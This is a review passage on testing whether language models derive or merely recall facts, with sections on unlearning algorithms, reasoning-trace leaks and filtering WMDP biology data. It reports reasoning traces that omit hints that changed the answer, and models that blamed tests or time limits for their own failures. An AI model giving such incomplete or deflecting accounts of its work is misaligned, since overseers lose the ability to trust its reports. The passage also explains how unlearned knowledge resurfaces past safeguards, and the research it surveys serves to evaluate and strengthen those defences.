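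A model may also assign a high probability to a fact because it can derive it. A model that has learned how pressure affects boiling will assign a higher probability to 88 °C than to 98 °C even if neither figure was in its training data. A tester could instead compare the probabilities of several wordings of the same fact. If one wording is much more probable than the others, the model has probably memorised that sentence. If all of them are equally probable, the model may have derived the fact, or its training data may have contained the fact in many different forms.

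Luo and colleagues also used a simpler test. They described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. They report that another model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. That answer alone isn't conclusive, because Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and a well-informed reader might have guessed him. Many such answers would be much harder to explain as guesses.

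Most of the leaks they looked for were in text added to the old documents later, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". A filter that judges a document by its main subject could similarly miss a fact in a caption or a list of links.

Later training could also have brought modern knowledge back in, because developers normally teach a model to follow instructions using answers that people or modern models wrote. Luo and colleagues therefore built every answer from a passage written before 1914. A program rejected any answer that contained a word missing from its passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, so people checked them for modern knowledge. A developer could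 apply a similar rule to a filtered model, but its answers would then be limited to the wording of approved sources.

### Removing or editing the trace

If a model gives the right answer without writing a reasoning trace, it probably didn't need the derivation. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* to choose mathematics problems for a study of five open reasoning models. They made each model answer five times, straight after the question, and kept the problem only if at least four answers were wrong.

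A model that immediately answers 88 °C has very likely stored the number. But a model that answers correctly only after reasoning may also have recalled it. Replacing the reasoning trace with meaningless text, as in the experiments on recall, can detect some of these cases. If the model still answers 88 °C after many repetitions of "Let me think.", it doesn't need the calculation in its trace.

Reading the trace is a poor way to tell which steps mattered. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps one at a time and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. When they chose the steps using measurements of the model's internal activity, they could cut the part of the trace that led to the answer to 18–31% of its steps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the steps by reading the text, 31–43% remained. Removing steps in random order worked better than following Gemini's ranking for every model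 and both sets of problems, although the random method had the advantage of trying to remove every step.

Gemini also labelled individual steps as important or removable, and was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small classifiers that used the reasoning model's internal activity reached at least 80%. The method that produced the correct labels also uses the model's internals, which may have favoured the classifiers. Gemini's result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a derivation by reading it.

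A trace can also omit what led to the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in the prompts of reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A filtered model could likewise use a number it remembered from a travel diary without saying so.

Editing the trace gives better evidence than reading it. A tester could change the air pressure in La Paz from 64% of the sea-level value to 70% and let the model continue. The correct result is then

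1/T = 1/373 − (8.314 / 40,700) × ln 0.70

or about 90 °C. If the model answers 90, its answer depends on the calculation. If it returns to 88 without explanation, it is probably using a remembered number. It might also return to 88 because it noticed that 70% was wrong, so the tester has to check whether it corrected the pressure first.

### Changing the premises and the laws

A tester can also change a fact in the question. Suppose turning water into steam took half as much heat as it does. Water in La Paz would then boil at about 76 °C, assuming it still boiled at 100 °C at sea level. No cookbook gives that boiling point for La Paz, so a model that gives it has almost certainly worked it out.

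If a model correctly changes its answer from 88 to 76 when the question is altered, it can do the calculation, but it may still have recalled the original answer, just as a person who can work out 7 × 8 by addition may have memorised the result. A model that answers 88 to both questions probably remembered that answer.

Such changes have exposed weaknesses before. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study of altered school mathematics problems in which accuracy on one variant fell by more than 60 percentage points. Zhang's own test goes further and changes the laws of physics, so that a model can't rely on memorised results. It covers three worlds:

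- In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block reaches its full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go.
- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because that is where it belongs.
- In the third, called Decay World, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup and the radius of an orbit.

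The models never see these laws. They get 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and work in four stages. First they propose rules that explain the observations. They then restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, use them to predict what happens in new situations, and finally check their work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a new session that receives only the final text of earlier stages, so no hidden reasoning carries over.

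A run passes if the first three stages are all correct. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also has to be well organised. Two language models mark the answers, and a person settles their disagreements if these are too common. Each model had five runs per world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
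| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The totals combine different kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 got the physics of the F = mv world right in all five runs, but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Without the requirement that rules be concise and well organised, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. Gemini's failures are more relevant to recall, because in four of its five runs it returned to the real law, F = ma, although the observations contradicted it.

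In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. None got the direction of a change wrong, but 23 got the size wrong, usually because the model reverted to a relation from ordinary physics. For example, a spring that starts with a swing of 10 cm should be down to about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. A model that assumes the spring's energy shrinks by 1% per second would predict 6 cm, because the swing depends on the square root of the energy. A tester who changes a premise should therefore check the number as well as the explanation, since a model may describe the altered world correctly but still use ordinary physics in its calculations.

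The models were also bad at finding their own mistakes. The model's review reported no errors in 67 to 83% of the runs that had one in the first three stages, depending on the world.

Five runs per model is a small sample, and models failed if they used a forbidden word from modern physics, even to say that the concept didn't apply. Only Decay World is unfamiliar, since textbooks describe Aristotle's mechanics at length and physics teachers know F = mv as a common beginner's mistake. The results may also understate what a filtered model could do, because defaulting to ordinary physics would help it with the boiling point in La Paz.

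### Removing a result and asking for it again

Invented worlds test whether a model can reason without memorised results, but a developer who filters data wants to know whether a model can work out a particular real-world fact. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model unlearn a known result and everything that leads directly to it, then asking the model to derive the result again. Yang wants to find out whether models can make scientific discoveries, but the same test would suit filtered knowledge.

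The *forget-closure* of a result is the material to remove from the training data. It includes every statement of the result, paraphrases, equivalent versions, intermediate results that imply it, and chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. For the boiling point of water in La Paz, it would include the 88 °C figure, tables of boiling points by altitude, and worked examples about other high cities.

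After unlearning, the researchers would check for leaks by asking the model about paraphrases of the result and related facts. They would look for traces of the result in the model's internal activity and see whether a little further training brings it back. They would also test unrelated knowledge to check that unlearning hadn't damaged the model generally.

The model then receives basic premises and tools from outside the forget-closure. Yang suggests starting with results that a computer can check. In one proposed pilot, the model would have to re-prove a theorem in a form that Lean accepts. In another, it would have to reinvent the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a text, and write a program that passes hidden tests.

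Yang reports no experiments. The hardest part of running one may be deciding what belongs in the forget-closure, the set of knowledge to remove. A mathematical theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that implies it would remove the axioms too and leave nothing to derive it from. Researchers therefore have to leave some of that knowledge in, and what they leave determines how hard the test is. The La Paz question takes about five steps if the Clausius–Clapeyron relation stays in the model, but otherwise the model first has to derive that relation from more basic laws of heat.

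A successful derivation is convincing only if unlearning actually removed the result. Unlearning may merely stop a model from naming a theorem that it can still use (see the next section). A failure is also hard to interpret. Yang treats it as a sign that the model depended on stored fragments, but the model might instead have lost a premise it was supposed to keep. Unlearning often damages related knowledge, as it did in the experiments on family relationships.

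Training a model from scratch on filtered text would avoid much of this damage, and the researchers could search that text for leaks. It would cost far more per result tested, so they would probably have to filter out many results at once. An otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text would show how well the filtered one could have done with the missing text.

### The enzyme dispute

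In September 2026, a disagreement about a biological finding showed how hard these checks are in practice. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes, and it characteristically contains a repeating pattern of DNA.

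The finding concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes over roughly 21 hours and picked out 20 promising candidates. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the enzyme was already known, and the company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system.

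Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The group had not published the work but had used Claude for much of it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also analysed data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used, and had told Claude about the unpublished results.

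Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot prove the company took his work. He considers it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested.

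Most of the leaks in the earlier table are possible here. The conversations are the most obvious source, but Anthropic denies training on them, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's unpublished work. There may also have been public clues. In 2023, a company Mestre had advised filed a patent covering the enzymes, which might have drawn attention to them even if it didn't describe the repeats. The New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times also quotes another researcher as saying that many people in the field knew about these systems.

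The prompt is another possible source. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not describe the exact prompts. Several of the scientists specialize in the field, so their choice of examples and databases could have unintentionally narrowed the search considerably.

The case also differs from the La Paz question because the agents could find the repeats by looking in the DNA data, rather than working from memory. Something Claude had already learned may still have helped the agent recognise the repeats as important. The agent's report can't show whether it did, for the same reason that a trace can't.

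Anthropic could give the same task to a model that finished training before Mestre's group first told Claude about the repeats, although an older model might fail simply because it was less capable. It could also plant an invented repeating pattern beside a different enzyme in a copy of the database and run the search again. If the agents found the planted pattern as readily as they found ART, that would show they can make this kind of discovery without having read about it. This would make Anthropic's account more plausible, but it wouldn't prove how the agents found ART.

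## What unlearned models recover by reasoning

*Unlearning as Ablation* proposed making a model unlearn a known result and then asking it to derive the result again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 20 computer science algorithms, ranging from Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers to Strassen's method for multiplying large grids of numbers.

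### Making a model forget an algorithm

The researchers removed 20 algorithms, one at a time, from three open models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion weights each) and Gemma-4-12B (12 billion). One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. To remove it, they first trained the model on about 3,000 examples of replies saying it didn't know the algorithm. They got these replies by asking the model about a random string of letters, then replacing the string with Dijkstra's name.

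The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. It answered 40 to 60 questions, 16 times each, and earned a reward only if its reply was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Some questions named the algorithm and asked what it was for, while others described the problem and asked how to solve it. The researchers started each reply with "Okay, I remember it:" so that the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to open with a refusal. They also trained it on ordinary mathematics and programming answers to preserve its other abilities.

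Another language model then judged the replies to about 50 test questions per algorithm. On average, 96% of replies from Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of the missing algorithm, compared with 94% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90% for Gemma. These rates somewhat overstate forgetting, because the judge also counted replies that contained too little information to tell.

### Asking for the algorithm again

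Each model then got a programming problem that the missing algorithm solves, with a limit on how fast the running time could grow. The prompt asked it to invent a new approach. The problem came in eight versions, and the model made 128 attempts at each of three hint levels. The first level gave no hint, the second gave the general idea (for Dijkstra's algorithm, to keep choosing the unvisited point that seems closest to the start), and the third described every step in words.

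In each attempt, the model had up to 20 rounds to run code and submit programs. After a failed submission, a second copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong without giving the solution. To pass, a program had to produce the right output on every test and take little longer than a reference version of the algorithm. The researchers also read every program that passed and rejected those that had not really solved the problem.

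| Average success rate | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, no hint | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| After unlearning, no hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| After unlearning, general hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| After unlearning, step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 easiest rated algorithms, those at levels 2 and 3 on the difficulty scale of Luogu, a programming website. The other nine, which no model recovered in any attempt, included all six at levels 4 to 7 and the two with no rating.

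The easy algorithm that no model recovered was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It reads the list once, storing only a candidate and a counter. A matching item adds 1 to the counter and a different one subtracts 1. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. For the list B, A, A, C, A, it ends with A. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote this program in 96% of attempts. Afterwards, it failed all 128 attempts without a hint but succeeded in every attempt with the step-by-step description.

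In one successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first submitted a program that treated every connection as the same length. It then tried Bellman–Ford, a slower algorithm that it had not unlearned, and exceeded the time limit. In the fourth round it produced the missing idea, scanning the unprocessed points for the closest one, and its program passed. In a failed attempt, the model was still submitting Bellman–Ford in round 20 and suggesting that the problem's time limit might be a mistake.

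Retaining a closely related algorithm didn't always help a model recover an unlearned one. Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a network with the smallest total length, has almost the same structure as Dijkstra's. Prim's repeatedly adds the point closest to the part already connected, while Dijkstra's picks the point closest to the start. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's in 88% of attempts but Prim's in only 3%, although it presumably still retained Dijkstra's when it was trying to recover Prim's.

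### How much did reasoning help?

The experiment's best evidence about extended reasoning comes from the two Qwen models, which are the same size. The developer trained the Thinking model to write a long reasoning trace and the Instruct model to answer without one. After unlearning, the Thinking model kept 37% of its original success rate and the Instruct model kept 17%.

The difference was largest for Huffman coding, which compresses text by giving common symbols shorter codes. Before unlearning, the Thinking model solved this problem in every attempt and the Instruct model in 84%. After unlearning, at least 95% of each model's replies to the test questions suggested that it had forgotten the algorithm. But the Thinking model still recovered the algorithm in 94% of attempts, while the Instruct model never did.

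This comparison is only suggestive, because the models' training differs in other ways and the Instruct model was a weaker programmer from the start. Reasoning may also have helped the Thinking model recall what unlearning had left behind, since models can store facts that they can recall only by reasoning. Reasoning made no difference in the nine hardest cases, which neither model recovered. Researchers could get better evidence by switching reasoning on and off in a single unlearned model.

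### Blocking only the name

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and stopped them from writing an algorithm's name by giving the tokens that begin it a probability of zero. When they blocked "Dijkstra", Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra", and when they blocked that too, it wrote "DJikstra". The final blocklist for this algorithm contained 42 tokens, including the beginnings of misspellings and of other algorithms' names.

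Success fell from 80.7% to 57.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 80.3% to 48.9% for Gemma-4-12B. It fell by 18 percentage points for a larger model with 27 billion weights and by 21 points for one with 31 billion.

A name probably helps a model recall the code that goes with it. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of connections with the lowest total weight that must be cut to split a network in two. On this problem, Qwen3-4B-Thinking normally wrote the algorithm's name in its trace and then the right program. With the name blocked, it looked only for the lowest-weight way to cut off a single point, and its success rate fell from 69.5% to zero. Its success rate on Euclid's algorithm stayed at 100%, perhaps because that algorithm is simple enough to write without the name.

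Blocking the tokens also interfered with ordinary reasoning. Average scores fell by 6 points on a school mathematics competition and 3.7 points on a programming benchmark, so part of the 23-point average loss may be unrelated to recall. But the loss is large enough to suggest that models depend heavily on names, as the researchers conclude. The blocked models failed much more often even though their weights still held everything they had learned about the algorithms. This complicates the main experiment, because an unlearned model that fails may likewise have lost only its usual way of recalling the algorithm.

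### Why feedback didn't add algorithms

The researchers call the copy that comments on failed programs a "generative verifier", although the test suite checks the programs. To measure how much the comments helped, they ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking first without comments and then with comments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model.

| Source of comments | Average success rate | Algorithms recovered |
|---|---|---|
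| None | 20.5% | 10 of 20 |
| A copy of the same model | 30.1% | 10 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.6% | 10 of 20 |

Without comments, the model's answers became shorter with each round and contained fewer new ideas. It sometimes attributed its failures to the tests or resubmitted a program that had already failed. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". With comments, the model kept working on the problem, so it succeeded more often on algorithms it could already find.

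For the other ten algorithms, the model needed an idea that the comments didn't contain. The reviewing model wasn't allowed to mention the correct solution, so it could point out that a program was too slow but not which approach to use instead. The number of algorithms recovered stopped growing within two to five rounds, so starting again was a better way to find new ones than continuing to revise. These results come from one small model, and a reviewer that could suggest approaches might have helped more.

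### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent these algorithms. Unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, so a model that had never seen an algorithm would presumably do no better. But this overlooks the harm that unlearning can do. In rough terms:

recovery after unlearning = recovery without ever seeing the algorithm + help from leftover knowledge − harm from unlearning

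The measured rate is an upper bound only if the leftover knowledge helps at least as much as unlearning harms.

Some knowledge probably remained after unlearning. The judge found signs of Dijkstra's algorithm in 28% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's replies to the test questions, and the model recovered the algorithm in 55.5% of attempts. Even high forgetting rates don't rule out remaining knowledge, because the test questions were about concepts and the recovery task required code.

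Unlearning also lowered Gemma's average score on the mathematics competition from 82% to 68%. The score fell to 53% after Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, and to 46% after it unlearned a method for undoing a text-compression step. Gemma did not recover either method without hints, possibly because it had become worse at reasoning in general.

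The step-by-step hints help to separate the two explanations. A model that can write the program from a description still has the necessary programming skill, so its failure without the description suggests that it couldn't find the idea. These are the results after unlearning for the nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, step-by-step hint | Gemma-4-12B, step-by-step hint |
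|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore majority vote | 100% | 87.5% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform | 100% | 48.4% |
| Pollard's rho | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Strassen | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Manacher | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| Hungarian | 24.2% | 17.2% |
| Stoer–Wagner | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| Hierholzer | 4.7% | 13.3% |

For the first five problems, at least one model usually succeeded when given the description. For the last four, both models usually failed even with the description, so their failure without hints is weak evidence about whether they could have found the idea. Before unlearning, Gemma solved these four problems in 71 to 94% of attempts with the same descriptions. It may have filled in details from memory then, or unlearning may have damaged its ability to write this kind of program.

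The reward used for unlearning could also have discouraged the model from deriving what it had unlearned. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge withheld the reward from any reply that correctly described the central idea, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. A model that had never seen the algorithm would not have had this training. The researchers tried to limit this effect by leaving the programming tasks out of the unlearning data, but one of the unlearning questions was nearly the same task. It asked how to find the shortest path when no connection has a negative length.

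Strict marking may lower the rate further. Gemma once solved the majority problem by picking 64 entries from the list and counting how often each occurred. The program passed the tests, but the researchers rejected it because it always picked the same positions, so someone could construct a list on which it failed. Their rule makes sense in a study of whether models can reinvent a particular algorithm, though someone who only wanted an answer might have accepted the program.

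The estimated recovery rate could therefore be too high or too low. It also comes from a single unlearning run for each model and algorithm, and the unlearned models are small by current standards.

### Knowledge left in the reasoning trace

Unlearning can suppress a model's correct final answers while leaving the knowledge in its reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues found this in two reasoning models after applying RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-set text. On the WMDP questions, final-answer accuracy fell from 62% to 31% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 76% to 31% for one with 14 billion, not far above chance.

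The researchers then had another language model check the traces. It found that 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger model's still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. For example, a model that had unlearned high-altitude cooking could write in its trace that water in La Paz boils below 90 °C and then answer 100 °C. These percentages include traces that contain only a related fact, so the share that reveal the answer is smaller.

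RMU leaves this gap because it trains the model on documents about the subject, and reasoning traces are a different kind of text, full of phrases such as "wait" and "I need to figure out". Wang and colleagues developed R²MU, which has the model write traces in response to pieces of the forget set and scrambles its internal activity on those traces too. It also keeps the model's activity unchanged on traces about mathematics. The share of traces with leaks fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, and both did nearly as well in mathematics as before. Without the mathematics traces, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

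Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found that a model can lose the ability to write coherently about a subject after R²MU removes it. They taught a model invented biographies of authors, used R²MU to remove some of them, and asked about the authors whose biographies were removed. The model's output was incoherent in 95 to 100% of cases, and it often repeated itself without finishing its trace. The traces contained almost no leaks because they were almost entirely unreadable. The mathematics scores wouldn't have revealed this, since the collapse occurred on questions about the removed subject. Such a model can't derive anything about that subject, but its failure isn't evidence of how hard the derivation is.

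The four other unlearning methods that Maccoby and Wang tested kept the traces more readable but leaked much more, with at most 67.5% of final answers free of the removed information. Their own method, REDaCT, leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace, cuts the trace off before the first sentence that reveals removed information, and inserts a signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. This removed every leak from the final answers and nearly every leak from the traces, while keeping the text coherent. But the model still stores the knowledge, so REDaCT works only while the developer controls how the model runs.

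### Questions that use the missing fact

A model may also fail to state a removed fact but still use it to answer another question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can't state Tom Cruise's nationality but can name the continent his country is in. Here the removed fact is a step towards the answer, whereas the studies of family relationships described earlier tested whether a removed fact follows from others that the model retains.

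The researchers wrote questions with six logical structures and tried six unlearning methods on three models. Their forgetting score is the percentage by which accuracy fell relative to the original model, so 100 means that the unlearned model got every question wrong, and a negative score means that it became more accurate. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Unlearning method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Elimination | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
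|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The task-vector method subtracts the change in weights that training on the unwanted facts would cause, and attention shifting makes the model pay less attention to important words in the forget set. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method looked fairly successful on direct questions and simple chains, the types most earlier benchmarks use, but much less so on elimination. Attention shifting showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge how much a model had forgotten.

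Qian and colleagues also tried to bring back suppressed answers with three existing techniques that give the model no new information. All three recovered some knowledge, though the amount varied greatly between unlearning methods. In 40 of the 54 comparisons, the techniques recovered a larger share of answers to multi-step questions than to direct ones.

Part of that difference may come from guessing, because there are far fewer continents than countries. A model that has completely forgotten Tom Cruise's nationality could still guess the continent. Many of the differences were also small. The benchmark is better evidence that unlearning depends on the form of the question than that multi-step reasoning in particular undoes it.

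### Forgetting a question without forgetting the claim

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found the same dependence without changing the logic of the question. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, contains claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote questions in several formats, such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided the questions into two sets. They trained a model to unlearn the answers in one set and tested it on both.

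Unlearning the first set of computer science questions with a method called gradient difference reduced OLMo's accuracy on that set from 94.2% to 58.2%. Its accuracy on the second set, which covered the same claims, fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. Unlearning had mostly reduced the model's ability to answer the particular questions it targeted, and the model could still use the underlying claims to answer others.

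With one method, forgetting did carry over to other questions about the same claims. After Llama-3-8B unlearned one set of questions about medical claims, its accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the other questions. But it also lost a lot of unrelated knowledge, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to 47%.

In the algorithm experiment, the models unlearned answers to questions about concepts and then had to write programs. If forgetting had carried over as poorly as it did in OLMo, they would have kept most of their ability to write the missing algorithms. Their success rates fell by more than half, so much of the forgetting must have carried over to programming, or unlearning must have done other damage.

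### From unlearned models to filtered ones

An unlearned model may be drawing on knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, so the leaks in reasoning traces and the correct answers to multi-step questions are little evidence that a filtered model could work out missing facts.

Failures are more informative, as long as the model kept the skills it needed. Qwen3-4B-Thinking could write the majority-vote program from a description every time, but never found the method by itself. This suggests that a filtered model of similar size and training would probably have trouble finding it too, although the unlearning reward may have discouraged Qwen3-4B-Thinking from deriving the method. The inference doesn't extend to much larger models.

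Derivation should also be harder after filtering, because a filter aimed at a whole subject would remove related algorithms such as Bellman–Ford too. The algorithm task had other advantages, since the prompt revealed that a fast enough solution existed and a computer could test each attempt within seconds. A model working out a missing fact in biology would usually have neither of these advantages.

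The effect of the hints is the result most likely to apply to filtered models. With a step-by-step description in the prompt, the unlearned models recovered most of their lost performance, and the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct did slightly better than the original model given the same description. A user could also give a filtered model such a description, but would first have to find one.

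## What tests of filtered models show about reasoning

Researchers can avoid the problem of knowledge that survives unlearning by training two models from scratch, one on the full training text and the other on a filtered copy. The models are otherwise the same, so any large difference in their knowledge comes from the filter.

Testing whether reasoning models can work out filtered knowledge requires a filtered model with reasoning training and an unfiltered counterpart for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models for *Deep Ignorance*, but none of them had reasoning training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had both filtered data and reasoning training, but they have no unfiltered counterparts.

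### Twins with and without a filter

The *Deep Ignorance* models each have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from more web pages, research papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and instructions. All the models had the same size, training settings and amount of text, so O'Brien and colleagues can attribute the differences between them to the filter.

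The researchers compared two main versions of a filter for the biology that WMDP tests. For the first 500 billion tokens, both used only the keyword list and discarded every document it caught. For the last 50 billion, the "strong" filter did the same and removed 9.36% of the documents. The "weak" filter passed the documents caught by the list to the classifier, which removed 4.96%.

Random guessing would score 25% on every row of this table:

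| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 easiest to guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions as completions, without options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the completion questions, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. With 1,076 questions, a guesser would score between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time. Models trained with the other two combinations of the filters scored 25.2% and 25.7%.

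The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points, and the weak one barely changed them. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effect on general abilities, including school and college biology, as minor. The filtered models therefore lacked the specific facts but kept most of the general science from which a model might derive them.

However, these models didn't have much general science to reason from. Even the unfiltered one answered only 45% of MMLU questions correctly. The keyword list also removed some ordinary biology, because it includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a test set, the list caught 98% of documents on the target subject, but fewer than half of the documents it caught were on that subject. A filter this strict could make the removed facts harder to derive by also removing the premises.

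O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents state them. It seems to work much less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. General science and step-by-step reasoning also appear throughout the training text, so a filter aimed at one subject would remove little of either.

### Guessing from the answer choices

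A model can score 46% on the original biology questions by always choosing the longest option, which is higher than either filtered model's score. A score of around 40% on the full set therefore doesn't show that a model knows any of the filtered biology.

The rule works because people who write test questions often make the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones. For the La Paz question, the options might be "45 °C", "100 °C", "130 °C" and "about 88 °C, because the air pressure is lower". Someone who had never heard of La Paz would probably pick the last one.

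O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with such clues by showing three models only the answer options. The models picked the right answer 50 to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the questions. Some clues must remain in the other 868, because the published figures imply that the three models would score about 27 to 34% on those from the options alone. The filtered models scored 34 to 35% on those 868 when shown the questions too, so much of their lead over chance could come from guessing based on the options.

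Guessing also depends partly on knowledge, because a model that has read about a subject is better at spotting an option that sounds wrong. On the 405 questions that were easiest to guess, the unfiltered model scored 73%, while the two filtered models scored 49% and 57%.

A side experiment gave another reason to distrust multiple-choice scores. The researchers added documents containing deliberately false biology to the last part of training to try to suppress the unwanted knowledge further. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at exploiting clues in the tests.

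The completion questions remove most of these clues. The researchers score each answer by how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the question. For an answer with n tokens, the score is

(1/n) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The researchers left out 197 questions that don't work without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

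The two formats give very different impressions of the filters. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the unfiltered model's lead over chance the filtered model keeps:

share kept = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept about half of the lead. On the completion questions, the model with the weak filter kept 16% of it, and the one with the strong filter kept none of it.

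The completion questions are the better measure, because a model can't answer them by comparing the options or choosing the longest. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on them, so small amounts of leftover knowledge would be hard to detect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scored 46%.

The question format would matter even more for a reasoning model, which can use a long trace to examine the options one at a time and reject those that conflict with basic science. Its score would rise with more reasoning even if it could not produce the right answer without the options.

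### Reading a fact in the prompt

In the closed-book test, the filtered models scored close to chance on the questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the text in the prompt with knowledge from its training.

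The filtered models therefore still understood enough vocabulary and general biology to find an answer in a passage about the subject. A model needs this ability to derive a filtered fact, because it can't reason from a premise it doesn't understand.

But the models only had to read the answers in the abstracts. In the La Paz example, a page that gave only the air pressure would test something closer to derivation, because the model would have to calculate the temperature from the pressure. *Deep Ignorance* has no test of this kind.

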